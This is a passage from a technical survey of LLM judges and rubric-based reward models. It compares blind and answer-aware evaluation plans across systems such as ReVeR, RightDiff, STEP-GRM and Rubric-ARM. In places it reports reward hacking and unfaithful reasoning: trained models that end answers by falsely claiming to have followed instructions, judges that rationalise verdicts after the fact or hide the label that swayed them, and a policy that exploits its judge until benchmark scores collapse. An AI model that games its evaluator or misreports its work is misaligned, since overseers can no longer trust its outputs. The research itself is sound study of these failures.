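In the last row, the judge must solve problems more reliably than it spots errors in given solutions. This is also the safest rule when the developer does not know *m*. If the judge's mistakes are unusual, a lower success rate at solving problems is enough, because a wrong reference often matches neither answer and only leaves the judge to guess. But models often make the same mistakes, especially when the judge and the model that wrote the answers are closely related. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models, and the gap was particularly large when they used their own references or none.

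GPT-4 met this condition on the elementary mathematics problems that it could solve alone but misjudged when it saw a wrong solution. Other tasks are easier to check than to solve. Finding two factors of 8,633 takes some searching, but checking 89 × 97 takes one multiplication. A judge should check answers to such tasks directly, since a reference would only add a chance to make a mistake. A developer can measure how well a judge solves and checks by having it solve problems with known results, then judge pairs of answers to the same problems without a reference.

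## Whether the plan should be written before the responses are seen

A judge that solves a problem before reading the answers can't copy a mistake from them. Similarly, if it writes the criteria in its plan before reading the answers, they can't influence the criteria. A plan is blind if the judge writes it from the instruction alone, and answer-aware if the judge reads the answers first. EvalPlanner's first training plans are blind, but the finished judge has both answers in its prompt when it plans. The developers of several later judges deliberately chose one design or the other, for opposite reasons.

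### What a blind plan protects against

A judge that writes its plan before seeing the responses can't choose criteria to suit a response it already prefers. Suppose a user wants a short note asking an upstairs neighbour to stop playing music after 10 pm, and two models each write one. A judge that reads both notes before planning might prefer the second because it sounds firmer, and then list "gives the neighbour a reason to comply" as a criterion. The evaluation would look principled even though the criterion was chosen to suit the second note.

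A plan written before the judge sees the responses can still favour one kind of answer over another. For example, the criterion "covers the topic thoroughly" helps long answers in every comparison.

A plan written before the judge sees the responses can also include requirements that both responses fail. For example, if two notes both leave out the time, a list of their differences won't mention it. The omission doesn't affect which note is better, but it matters when the judge's scores are used to train a model, because the model won't learn from those scores to include the time.

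The third advantage is that a blind plan can be reused. To rank 16 answers to one instruction, a judge can write one plan and check each answer against it. Comparing every pair of answers, with a separate plan for each pair, would take 120 plans. A knockout tournament would need only 15, but the judge would apply different standards in different rounds.

### What a blind plan can miss

Suppose the judge writes its plan before seeing the responses, and its plan for the note has four criteria. Both notes ask politely for quiet after 10 pm, but the second adds that the landlord has already agreed there is a problem, though the user never mentioned a landlord.

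| Criterion | First note | Second note |
|---|---|---|
| Asks the neighbour to stop playing music | yes | yes |
| Gives the time, 10 pm | yes | yes |
| Is polite | yes | yes |
| Is short | yes | yes |

The notes tie on every criterion in the plan, so the judge must choose arbitrarily or use a standard outside it. A judge that read the notes before writing its plan would see the mention of the landlord and check whether that note invents facts, which settles the comparison.

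A careful planner might have included that criterion anyway, but no plan can anticipate every mistake, and most of the criteria in a long plan don't affect the verdict. In *CDRRM*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined an existing set of rubrics, most of which had at least seven criteria. They randomly deleted a few criteria from each and retrained a judge on the rest. The judge's accuracy was 95.65% with the full rubrics, and the deletions changed it by at most 0.42 points.

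### OpenRubrics: answers in training, instruction alone in use

One compromise is to learn from example answers which criteria tend to matter, then write the plan before seeing the answers to be judged. In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4.1-mini an instruction with either a better and a worse answer, labelled as such, or a longer ranked list. The model had to extract the instruction's explicit requirements as "hard rules", note what made the better answer better, and turn each observation into a general "principle". The prompt ruled out any criterion that mentioned the particular topic. They then had the model judge the same answers with the resulting rubric, and for each pair they kept the rubric only if it led to the known preference.

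Liu and colleagues fine-tuned one small model to write these rubrics from the instruction alone and another to judge with them. The system, Rubric-RM, averaged 70.1% over ten test sets at 8B parameters, compared with 57.7% for the same base model prompted to write a rubric and judge. They credit the gain to the contrast between answers and to the filtering. The comparison can't establish this, because the trained judge also learned from a stronger model's evaluations. To establish it, they would have needed a second rubric writer trained on rubrics that GPT-4.1-mini wrote without seeing the answers.

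### ReVeR: the instruction alone throughout

Two of the OpenRubrics researchers later rejected that use of answers. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, Liu and Wang (2026) argue that criteria drawn from a pair of answers overlook requirements that both answers meet or both fail. A model trained on such criteria may overlook the same kinds of requirements even when it plans from the instruction alone. Their system, ReVeR, released in October 2026, writes its criteria without seeing the answers, both in training and in use.

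ReVeR's rubric writer first reasons about what the user wants and how an answer could fail, then writes hard rules and principles. A separate judge model reads one answer at a time and can run up to three short Python programs to check things like word counts. It scores each hard rule 0 or 1 and each principle from 0 to 100. The total is

*S* = (number of hard rules satisfied) + (average principle score) / 101

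The second term is always below 1, so principles matter only when two answers satisfy the same number of hard rules.

In one case, the user asks for a college recommendation that contains the letter *p* at least 15 times. Neither answer names a college, so both fail the first hard rule. The answer with 16 *p*'s satisfies three hard rules and scores 10 on the only principle, for a total of 3 + 10/101 = 3.10. The other, with 13, scores 2.00. The better answer wins, but its score is still lower because it failed the main request.

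For training, a larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, wrote a rubric from each instruction and scored the two answers separately. Liu and Wang kept the 30,310 of 41,388 examples in which the preferred answer scored higher, so the preference labels affected which rubrics they kept but not their content. They fine-tuned 4B models on these examples, then trained the rubric writer further with online reinforcement learning. The table compares ReVeR with Rubric-RM and Rubric-ARM, another system whose rubric writer learned from contrasts between answers.

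| Judge | IFEval pairs | Precise IF | Focus | Mean of 11 sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained 4B model, ReVeR's procedure | 70.7 | 27.7 | 63.0 | 57.0 |
| ReVeR 4B, fine-tuned | 81.4 | 51.5 | 75.3 | 68.1 |
| ReVeR 4B, after reinforcement learning | 83.3 | 55.0 | 69.6 | 69.1 |
| Rubric-RM 8B | 67.0 | 34.4 | 82.2 | 63.9 |
| Rubric-ARM 8B | 70.8 | 41.9 | 89.4 | 66.3 |

ReVeR leads in the first two columns, which test exact instructions, and trails on Focus. But these systems differ in more than whether the plan is written before the responses are seen. ReVeR also uses a newer base model, a different teacher, separate scoring of each answer, and a Python interpreter. The interpreter explains the different result in the college case, where Rubric-ARM wrote the same rule about the letter *p* but its judge miscounted and chose the wrong answer in every run.

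Liu and Wang also compared the rubrics with the human ones in RubricBench. On instruction-following prompts, 48.3% of ReVeR's criteria matched a human criterion, compared with 26.4% for Rubric-RM, and ReVeR's rubrics covered slightly more of the human criteria (47.2% against 43.8%). This favours the blind design, but the human experts also worked from the instruction alone, and ReVeR's prompt includes examples from RubricBench that may have led it to copy the experts' style.

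ReVeR's results also show how often blind plans leave answers tied. On RubricBench, the two answers satisfied the same number of hard rules in about 60% of chat pairs and 39% of instruction-following pairs. On the instruction-following pairs, the fine-tuned system was right 75.8% of the time when hard rules decided the outcome, but only 43.4% of the time, no better than guessing, when principles did. If another criterion could settle the tied pairs as reliably as hard rules settle the rest, accuracy on these pairs would rise from 61.0% to about 76%. That estimate is probably optimistic, because pairs that tie on explicit requirements are likely to be harder.

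General criteria can sometimes catch a difference that nobody foresaw. For the RubricBench question about saving 120,000 over 30 years, ReVeR's rubric accepts either a request for the interest rate or a stated assumption, and requires any calculation to be correct. The answer that assumed 3% lost because it gave $336,960.71 instead of the correct $291,271.50.

The reinforcement learning step tested what happens when a model writes rubrics without seeing the answers but is rewarded for separating them. A rubric earned a reward only if the preferred answer scored higher, so a tie earned nothing. In the table, F1 combines the share of human criteria that the rubrics included with the share of rubric criteria that matched human ones.

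| RubricBench | Chat, before | Chat, after | Instructions, before | Instructions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard rules, share of criteria | 48.2 | 37.8 | 66.1 | 52.5 |
| Tied pairs | 3.5 | 0.9 | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| F1 with human rubrics | 32.1 | 27.0 | 46.3 | 38.1 |
| Accuracy | 52.7 | 52.3 | 61.0 | 62.1 |

Ties became rarer, but accuracy barely changed and the rubrics became less similar to the human ones. The criteria that disappeared included explicit requirements, such as writing entirely in Spanish. If both answers are in Spanish, that requirement can't distinguish them and earns no reward, but it would certainly matter to a user who received a reply in English.

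Requirements like this should matter most when a judge supplies training rewards. Liu and Wang used each system to choose preference pairs for DPO on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model's average over four benchmarks rose from 53.9 to 57.9 with the fine-tuned ReVeR and to 57.4 with the later version. It reached 55.1 with Rubric-RM and 55.5 with Rubric-ARM. With online reinforcement learning, Rubric-ARM's rewards lowered the average to 51.8. Of the resulting model's 541 answers on IFEval, 56 ended by claiming to have followed the instructions, compared with one for the original model. Such a claim may sway a judge that only reads the answer, but it doesn't affect a program's word count. This result, too, may be due more to the interpreter than to blind planning.

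### Adding criteria as new faults appear

Some faults emerge only during training, so a plan written beforehand is unlikely to cover them. For example, a model trained on rubric scores may start calling its own advice "the most relevant", which can fool the judge. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) keep a human rubric for each prompt and add criteria as training proceeds.

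At each step, o3-mini is prompted with the task prompt, the existing rubric and two unlabelled answers, one from the model in training and one from an earlier version of it. It looks for differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into weighted criteria. Eight such comparisons leave about eight new criteria once duplicates are removed, and the judge applies the enlarged rubric to all of the trained model's new answers to that prompt. o3-mini therefore sees answers throughout training, but it only adds to a rubric that was written without seeing any, so requirements that every answer fails stay in place.

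Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with several versions of the rubric. The table shows how often its answers after training beat another model's on two sets of open-ended requests.

| Added to the human rubric | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
| The same general criteria for every prompt | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 |
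| Criteria from one answer at a time | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 |
| Criteria from two answers, current and original model | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 |
| Criteria from two answers, current and previous step | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

Criteria drawn from two answers gave better results than criteria drawn from one, which supports the idea that comparing answers reveals what matters. On AlpacaEval, however, the best version gained 8.6 points on the ordinary score but only 2.4 on the score that controls for length, so some of the new criteria probably encouraged longer answers. Rezaei and colleagues also did not test the blind equivalent, in which o3-mini would add criteria to the human rubric without seeing any answers.

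### RightDiff: both answers in view

Chen, Huang and colleagues (November 2026), in *RIGHTDIFF*, make the strongest case for reading the responses before writing the plan. They argue that a preference between two responses often depends on a few differences, which a judge can identify only by reading both. Their judge lists the differences and labels each as material or immaterial. It then turns the material ones into a rubric, checks both responses against each criterion, and gives a verdict. Length and formatting count as immaterial unless the user asked for them.

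Chen and colleagues also recognise that a model given both answers may write criteria to defend a first impression. When they created training examples, they therefore had the teacher model write the rubric from the instruction and the list of differences, without the full answers. They did not tell it which answer people preferred, and they required it to support each hard rule with a quotation from the instruction.

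That separation is only partial, because the list describes what each answer does better and quotes up to 20 words from each. The teacher could often guess the winner from this and write criteria to match. The finished judge has no separation, since it writes everything in one pass with both answers in its prompt. Like EvalPlanner, it can keep its criteria independent of the verdict it expects only by learning to do so.

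The second stage of training, online reinforcement learning, is meant to control this directly. A separate model compares the differences and criteria in the judge's evaluation with those in the teacher's. The reward is the degree of match if the verdict is correct and zero otherwise. In the table, a verdict is spurious if it is correct but the teacher's evidence doesn't support it.

| Training of the 8B judge | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Spurious verdicts |
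|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 84.2 | 73.5 | 11.5% |
| Then reward for correct verdicts | 85.4 | 71.8 | 21.6% |
| Then reward for correct verdicts with matching evidence | 86.1 | 76.1 | 5.1% |

When the judge was rewarded only for its verdict, spurious verdicts nearly doubled. Advocates of blind plans fear this failure, although "spurious" here means disagreement with a teacher that had itself compared the answers. Checking the evidence reduced such verdicts and improved accuracy on RM-Bench, where polished wrong answers can mislead a judge that relies on shortcuts. The reward also needed limits to prevent gaming. When Chen and colleagues removed the cap on how many claims could earn credit, the judge listed 8.1 differences per pair instead of 3.3 and was slightly less accurate.

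The claim that RightDiff beats all open reward models holds only for the models it was compared with. CDRRM, which also shows its rubric writer both answers at inference time, reached 92.0% on RewardBench and 85.8% on RM-Bench at the same model size. Its rubric writer was trained on rubrics that explain why one answer had won, so when given a new pair, it may pick a winner first and then write criteria that pass that choice on to the judge.

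### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment seems to vary only whether the plan writer sees the answers being judged. The closest comparison is between separate systems of the same size. The table compares them on the three test sets they share, using Rubric-RM's scores measured by Liu and Wang.

| 4B judge | Training plans written from | Plans in use written from | RewardBench Chat | Chat Hard | RM-Bench Chat |
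|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReVeR | instruction | instruction | 85.4 | 74.3 | 65.4 |
| Rubric-RM | instruction and labelled answers | instruction | 89.6 | 72.0 | 64.8 |
| RightDiff | instruction and differences | instruction and both answers | 89.7 | 81.0 | 71.2 |

RightDiff's lead on the two harder sets fits the argument for answer-aware plans, because few explicit rules separate close answers in ordinary conversation. But the lead may have other causes, since RightDiff compares answers directly while ReVeR scores them separately, and the systems were trained on different data. Scores for the same judge also vary between papers. Rubric-RM's 8B version scores 62.2% on RM-Bench in *CDRRM* and 70.0% in *RIGHTDIFF*.

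Two experiments hold more constant, but they use sample answers instead of the ones under judgment. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) had one model write checklists either from the instruction alone or from the instruction and answers of varying quality by smaller models. GPT-4o preferred the checklists written with answers for 51.2% of 500 instructions and those written without them for 40.6%. In a manual check of 50 instructions, the split was 56% to 38%, which could be chance. The checklists written with answers were rated more comprehensive in the manual check but less comprehensive by GPT-4o. They also worked better in training. However, the prompt that included answers also had the model look for ways an answer could fail, so the answers were not the only difference.

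*Rubrics on Trial* (2026) describes a way to write the plan without seeing the real answers while still learning from contrasts between answers. The system generates pairs of answers to the instruction, uses them to compare candidate rubrics, and revises the rubric over several rounds. It averaged 79.24% over nine test sets, against 74.28% when it compared only the text of the rubrics. Some of the benefit of seeing answers may therefore come from seeing any plausible answers, rather than the two being judged.

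A direct test would have one model write plans for the same pairs under three conditions, with the same prompt and length limit:

1. the instruction alone;
2. the instruction and two other answers to it;
3. the instruction and the two answers under judgment, in random order and without labels.

A second, fixed model would then apply each plan to the pair in both orders. If the third condition beat the second, seeing the actual answers would help beyond what examples provide. RubricBench's 1,147 pairs would be enough to detect a moderate effect. If two conditions gave different results on 20% of pairs, the standard error of the gap between them would be about 1.3 points.

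Accuracy alone would not show whether the plan should be written before the responses are seen, because a planner that has seen them can raise accuracy by building an unstated verdict into the plan. The researchers could test for this by having the planner name its preferred response before it plans, then checking whether the plan favours that response even when it is wrong. They should also apply each plan to new responses to the same instruction. A plan fitted to the original pair should be less accurate on the new responses, while a plan written without seeing any responses should work about as well as before.

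## Whether correct verdicts rest on correct criteria and checks

A judge with both answers in its prompt can choose one before it writes its first criterion. Suppose a user asks for a vegetarian dinner that takes less than half an hour. Answer A is a 20-minute curry with headings and a shopping list. Answer B is a plain paragraph about a stew that simmers for an hour. A judge that favours headings will correctly choose A, but may justify the choice by writing that A is clearer and more complete, without adding up the cooking times. The same judge would have chosen B if B had the headings instead.

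When a judge writes reasons to fit a choice that has other causes, researchers call it post-hoc rationalisation. In that case, the written plan is not evidence of how the judge reached its verdict.

Outcome-only training doesn't discourage this, because an evaluation that adds up the cooking times earns the same reward as one that praises the headings if both reach the same verdict. Lucky verdicts are also common. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* that a faulty argument in mathematics rarely ends in the right number, but a judge that compares two answers has only two possible verdicts. If a judge has a sound reason on 60% of pairs and guesses on the rest, it will be right on 80% of all pairs, and a quarter of its correct verdicts will be guesses.

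Real judges are in this range. The same researchers compared judges' critiques with human ones and found flawed critiques behind 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, and 44% of those from a 7B version of RM-R1. Correct answers to math problems rarely came with invalid reasoning.

### Explanations that omit the cause

Irrelevant labels test this directly, because the experimenter knows what changed the verdict. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) attached invented labels to pairs of answers, for example dating one to 1950 and the other to 2025, then swapped the labels. On creative writing, Claude 3 Haiku chose the first text 71 percentage points more often when that text had the newer date, and none of its explanations mentioned the date. GPT-4o's verdicts on factual answers shifted by 30 points, and its explanations didn't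 mention the dates either. About half of Gemma 3's and Qwen3's explanations of factual verdicts mentioned the dates, but their verdicts still shifted by 37 and 32 points.

The output format in this experiment put the choice before the reason, so the judge probably wrote its explanations after its verdicts. A judge that reasons first might do better, but criteria alone don't ensure it. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, warn that a judge can go through accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency in turn and still make each one fit a misleading label. In their alternative, the judge first writes notes on each summary under each criterion, citing passages from the source. It then scores the summaries using only those notes, which it cannot edit. They found that this made verdicts and explanations markedly more stable when the labels changed.

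EvalPlanner cannot edit its plan after writing it, but its verdict can depend on something in the answers that appears in neither the plan nor the checks.

### Comparing a judge's reasons with human reasons

A second model can't reliably tell whether a judge's reasons are sound just by reading them. On 49 critiques that people had marked as correct or flawed, GPT-5 mini agreed with the marks 49% of the time when it assessed the critiques directly, and 86% of the time when it compared their main points with those in a human critique. Most tests therefore use HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people explained their preferences.

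*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to split these explanations into separate reasons. Each judge under test lists its five most important reasons, and another model matches them one to one with the human reasons, so a single vague reason can't count several times. The score, rationale consistency, is the share of human reasons that the judge recovers, with partial credit for partial matches.

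The best of 19 models recovered only about 40%. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini chose the right answer about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower.

In one example, the judges o3 and o3-mini reach the same correct verdict for very different reasons. A user asks for advertisements for a product called Tips that stay within 100 characters and include the idea of playing a game in advance. Answer A never names the product and exceeds the limit. Answer B names it and stays within the limit, but leaves out the idea of playing in advance. Both judges choose B, as the human expert did. o3 counts the characters, identifies the missing name, and gives three of the expert's four reasons. o3-mini gives none of them. It credits B for its emoji and for a heading that describes the advertisements as under 100 characters, without counting the characters.

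A judge can also have a good reason that the human annotator left out, so a low score doesn't prove rationalisation. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a more lenient measure, which counts a correct verdict as spurious if the judge missed the decisive reason in a reference explanation. On HelpSteer3, 59.0% of the correct verdicts from RRM-32B, a judge trained to reason, were spurious, compared with 40.0% for the general model Qwen3-14B. The two had almost the same accuracy, at 74.7% and 74.1%.

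Gemini 3 Pro wrote the references for HelpSteer3 by summarizing human reviews. For the other two test sets, Lai and colleagues told Gemini which answer had won and had it explain why, so those references are themselves post-hoc. Gemini also decided whether each judge's explanation matched the reference, which probably makes its own rate of 5.6% on HelpSteer3 look better than it should. Its decisions agreed well with people's in a check of 53 cases.

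### What outcome-only training does to the reasons

Both groups then trained Qwen3 judges with online reinforcement learning, first rewarding only the verdict and then the reasons as well. Higher numbers are better in the first two rows below, and lower numbers in the last two.

| Measure | Before | Verdict rewarded | Verdict and reasons rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reasons recovered, HelpSteer3 | 25.1% | 21.1% | 37.2% |
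| Human reasons recovered, creative writing | 23.9% | 16.8% | 25.3% |
| Spuriously correct verdicts, 14B judge | 40.0% | 46.9% | 29.2% |
| Spuriously correct verdicts, 8B judge | 45.8% | 44.6% | 34.6% |

In three of the four rows, outcome-only training made the reasons worse. This happened to the 14B judge in the third row even as its accuracy rose from 74.1% to 75.5%. The exception is the 8B judge on HelpSteer3, although its spurious rate rose slightly on the two other test sets. Outcome-only training therefore doesn't always make a judge's reasons worse, but it doesn't prevent them from getting worse.

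Wang and colleagues also found that the share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 17.8% to 62.0% after outcome-only training. With a reward for reasons, the share fell to 0.05%. They take the rise as a sign that the judge often picks a winner first. That is plausible, but one-sided praise could also just be a shorter way to write the same evaluation.

Their reward for reasons is

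*R*_reasons = (1/*H*) Σ_k *P*(*k*) · *m*(*k*)

where *H* is the number of human reasons, *m*(*k*) is 1 if the judge's *k*-th reason matches one of them and 0 otherwise, and *P*(*k*) is the share of its first *k* reasons that match. If there are four human reasons and the judge's first and third reasons match, the reward is (1 + 2/3) / 4 = 0.42. If the second and third match instead, it is (1/2 + 2/3) / 4 = 0.29, so the judge gains by putting its best reasons first. The total reward multiplies this by 1 for a correct verdict and by 0 for a wrong one. Wang and colleagues also tried rewarding the reasons alone, and the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning.

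Judges that gave better reasons also gave more accurate verdicts. Compared with outcome-only training, the combined reward raised accuracy on JudgeBench from 70.0% to 79.1% for a 14B judge and from 75.7% to 82.0% for a 30B one. On RM-Bench, the gains were about 3 and 2 points. These gains don't prove that well-founded reasoning is more accurate in itself, because the judges also learned from lists of human reasons, which contain far more information than preference labels.

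Sound reasons matter most when a developer uses the judge to train another model. Lai and colleagues used their judges to train Qwen3-8B, which averaged 53.9 over eight benchmarks before this training.

| Judge that supplied the reward | 8B judge | 14B judge |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3 | 58.1 | 59.1 |
| Trained on verdicts | 57.6 | 59.4 |
| Trained on verdicts and reasons | 59.7 | 61.7 |

Training a judge on verdicts alone barely changed its usefulness, while training it on reasons as well added about two points. When RRM-32B was the judge, the reward kept rising but the benchmark scores of the model trained against it collapsed, which suggests that the model had learned to exploit whatever RRM-32B was responding to.

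Across the judges tested, the share of verdicts on HelpSteer3 that were both correct and well reasoned had a correlation of 0.947 with the trained model's average score, compared with 0.366 for accuracy alone. The gap is less certain than it looks, because it comes from only a handful of judges, several of them trained to score well on the first measure. However, Wang and colleagues found a similar benefit. Using their judge instead of the outcome-only one raised a model's score from 62.0% to 69.1% on creative writing and from 19.1% to 21.2% on hard prompts.

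### STEP-GRM checks each criterion separately

These rewards treat an explanation as a list of points to match. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, by Chen and colleagues, introduces STEP-GRM, which supervises the criteria and the checks separately. Its judge writes a rubric for the pair of answers, decides whether each criterion favours A, B or neither, and then gives a final verdict. The judge has access to both answers throughout, so its plan is answer-aware.

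Chen and colleagues started with about 109,000 answer pairs, each with a structured evaluation by a much larger Qwen model. They used 20,000 for supervised fine-tuning of the judge. From the rest, they selected 5,000 that the fine-tuned judge got right in two to six of eight attempts, and used those for online reinforcement learning.

A second model, called the probe, checks the judge's work on each criterion. Chen and colleagues trained this 4B model on evaluations broken into single criteria, then froze it so that the judge and the probe could not drift towards each other during training. The probe receives the instruction, both answers and one criterion. It is not given the rest of the rubric or the judge's final verdict, so it cannot adjust its decision to fit them.

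The reward for an evaluation is

*R* = *R*_verdict + *R*_criteria + 0.2 · *R*_format

*R*_verdict is 1 if the final verdict is correct, *R*_criteria is the share of criteria on which the judge and the probe agree, and *R*_format rewards well-formed output.

Suppose the judge compares the two dinners on cooking time, vegetarian ingredients, quantities and brevity, and favors the curry on all four. The probe favors the curry on cooking time and the stew on brevity, and scores the other two criteria as ties. The judge's overall verdict is correct, but it matches the probe on only one of the four criteria, so it earns 1 + 0.25 + 0.2 = 1.45. Matching the probe on all four would have earned it 2.2. A wrong verdict with all four criteria marked correctly would earn 1.2, but nothing under the reward that Wang and colleagues use.

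*R*_criteria has an obvious loophole, because a judge could write only trivial criteria and mark them all as ties. The other part of STEP-GRM guards against this by teaching the judge which criteria to write. During training, the same model rereads each evaluation it has written, this time with a reference rubric in its prompt. For each token, Chen and colleagues calculate

Δ = log π(token | with reference rubric) − log π(token | without it)

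and give the token a weight of σ(5Δ), where σ again turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the reference rubric doubles a token's probability, the weight is 0.97, and if it halves the probability, the weight is 0.03. An extra term in the loss, with a coefficient of 0.1, then pulls the judge towards writing the supported tokens without the reference. The finished judge uses neither the reference rubric nor the probe.

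The table shows the results on HelpSteer3. The second column shows how well the judge's criteria agree with those in the human feedback, and the third shows how often the judge was right on the criteria that matched.

| Judge | Correct verdicts | Agreement with human criteria | Correct on matched criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 72.75 | 30.18 | 58.62 |
| Then verdict rewarded | 74.93 | 27.43 | 54.28 |
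| STEP-GRM without rubric guidance | 76.15 | 28.76 | 63.37 |
| STEP-GRM without the probe's reward | 75.56 | 32.47 | 56.45 |
| Full STEP-GRM | 76.68 | 35.25 | 65.75 |

Outcome-only training raised verdict accuracy by about 2 points while the criteria and the checks both got worse. This is hard to explain if the judge's verdicts follow from its checks. The judge's agreement with the probe also fell sharply during that training.

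In the ablations, the judge made more accurate checks when trained with only the probe's reward, but its criteria agreed with the human ones less than they had after SFT. With only the rubric guidance, it wrote better criteria but checked them less accurately than before. Training a judge on one of these skills evidently doesn't teach it the other.

Even after full STEP-GRM training, the judge's reasoning is still far from human reasoning. It finds and correctly checks an estimated 23% of the human criteria, compared with about 18% after SFT and 15% after outcome-only training. These estimates multiply the second column by the third, assuming the second column is roughly the share of human criteria that the judge found.

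Accuracy on standard benchmarks improved less. A 4B judge's average on RewardBench and RM-Bench was 77.6% after SFT, 78.3% after outcome-only training and 79.7% with STEP-GRM. The STEP-GRM average fell to 78.6% without the probe's reward and to 78.9% without the rubric guidance. It also fell to 78.9% when an untrained 32B model replaced the trained 4B probe, and a trained 8B probe did no better than the 4B one. Judging one criterion in isolation therefore seems to be a narrow skill that a small model can learn.

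Chen and colleagues also used the 8B judge to choose preference pairs for DPO on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model's win rate rose from 51.3% to 56.6% on Arena-Hard and from 33.5% to 47.7% on AlpacaEval (36.2% to 42.1% with length control). These results show that the judge is useful, but not that supervising its criteria made it so, because Chen and colleagues did not train a comparison model with the outcome-only judge.

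### What this implies for EvalPlanner

Saha and colleagues select EvalPlanner's training traces only by whether the verdict is correct, which exposes it to the same risk. The plan cancels out of the published DPO loss, so training should mostly affect the execution. If following a plan accurately leads to the wrong verdict, an execution that misreports one check can reach the right verdict, and DPO will then train the model to prefer it to the accurate one. EvalPlanner's checks are therefore likely to deteriorate more than its criteria.

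The damage could also be smaller than in the experiments above. EvalPlanner learns from fixed sets of samples in two rounds of DPO. The other judges were trained continually on a reward for verdicts, which gives shortcuts more opportunity to spread, and J1's online training is closer to theirs. The seed model also wrote EvalPlanner's first plans without seeing the answers, so it could not have chosen the criteria in those plans to favour one answer. The largest EvalPlanner judges, at 70B parameters, are also much larger than the judges whose reasons deteriorated.

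Nobody has published these measurements for EvalPlanner. Saha and colleagues write that thinking before judging could improve "evaluation accuracy and transparency", but they measured only accuracy in their experiments. A developer could split EvalPlanner's executions into separate checks, use a frozen probe to judge each one, and compare the results before and after DPO. The developer could also measure how many of HelpSteer3's human-written reasons appear in the plans.

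A judge that recovers every human reason might still have reached its verdict in some other way. To find out whether a check affects the verdict, a developer has to change the check. In the dinner example, the developer could edit the judge's text to say that the curry takes an hour and the stew 20 minutes, then let the judge continue. If it still chose the curry, the cooking time had little influence on its verdict. Similar edits to rubrics strongly affected the verdicts of the latent-reasoning judge LatentGRM, so a judge trained on written evaluations can depend on its criteria, but it is unknown whether EvalPlanner does.

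### Training the rubric writer and the judge in turn

Another way to improve the plan is to give it a reward of its own. In Rubric-ARM, which Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, describe, one 8B model writes a rubric *r* from the instruction alone and another uses it to compare the answers. Together they maximise the probability of a correct verdict:

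*J* = Σ_r *p*(*r* | *x*) · *p*(correct verdict | *x*, *a*, *b*, *r*)

Training the rubric writer changes how often it produces each rubric, while training the judge changes how accurate the judge is with a given rubric. Suppose the writer produces two rubrics equally often, and the judge is right 90% of the time with one and 50% with the other. The judge's overall accuracy, *J*, is then 0.70. If the writer learns to produce the better rubric 80% of the time, *J* rises to 0.82 even though the judge has not changed. None of EvalPlanner's published DPO pairs compares plans by how accurate the judge is with each.

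Xu and colleagues alternate between training the judge and training the rubric writer. While the rubric writer is fixed, the judge gets one reward for a correct verdict and another for addressing every criterion with an explanation. They then hold the judge fixed, and the writer samples several rubrics for each instruction. A rubric's reward is 1 if the judge's most probable evaluation under it ends in the correct verdict, and 0 otherwise. If both models changed at once, a rubric's reward could rise or fall only because the judge had changed.

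In one example, a user writes at length about armed conflict and then asks whether a thumb war is violent. Rubric-ARM's rubric requires the answer to address thumb wars directly, and the judge correctly rejects an answer about ordinary war. Another judge, JudgeLRM, chooses that answer.

Rubric-ARM averaged 74.8% across ten test sets, compared with 70.1% for Rubric-RM, which learned both rubric writing and judging through SFT alone. The ablations changed the training procedure.

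| Version of Rubric-ARM | Mean of 10 sets | Precise IF | Mean with 5 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full training | 74.8 | 41.9 | 76.2 |
| Rubric writer trained before the judge | 72.4 | 24.4 | 74.9 |
| No reward for format | 72.6 | 25.6 | 75.5 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the judge should be trained before the rubric writer, because a weak judge gives the rubric writer a noisy signal. That makes sense, but about three quarters of each drop in the single-vote mean comes from one test set, Precise IF. Most of the loss on that set disappears with five votes. Training order and the format reward may therefore mainly make the judge more reliable on exact instructions.

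*RUBRIC-ARROW* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a later version, scores one answer at a time. For each criterion, the score is the probability the judge gives to "true" minus the probability it gives to "false". The answer's total is the weighted average of these scores, so two answers that pass every criterion can still have different totals. A rubric earns a reward if the preferred answer scores higher under it, minus a penalty for length and repetition.

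Alternating training from the same fine-tuned models raised the average over the ten test sets from 69.3% to 73.1%, or to 72.3% without the length penalty. It also produced a better judge for training other models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 80.7 on IFEval after DPO with the final judge and 78.0 after DPO with the SFT-only judge.

The evidence for the probability scores is mixed. Jiang and colleagues compare them with random scores, which overturn many verdicts that were already correct. A fairer comparison would keep the pass-or-fail verdicts and break only the ties at random. Based on the published counts, this would give about 78% on InfoBench, compared with 84% for probability scores. On IFBench, another set of exact instructions, it would give about 70%, compared with 71%.

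Neither project reports how much of the improvement came from better rubrics, because neither trained the judge while leaving the rubric writer unchanged. When ReVeR's developers trained only the rubric writer with reinforcement learning, accuracy on RubricBench barely changed and the rubrics became less like human ones.

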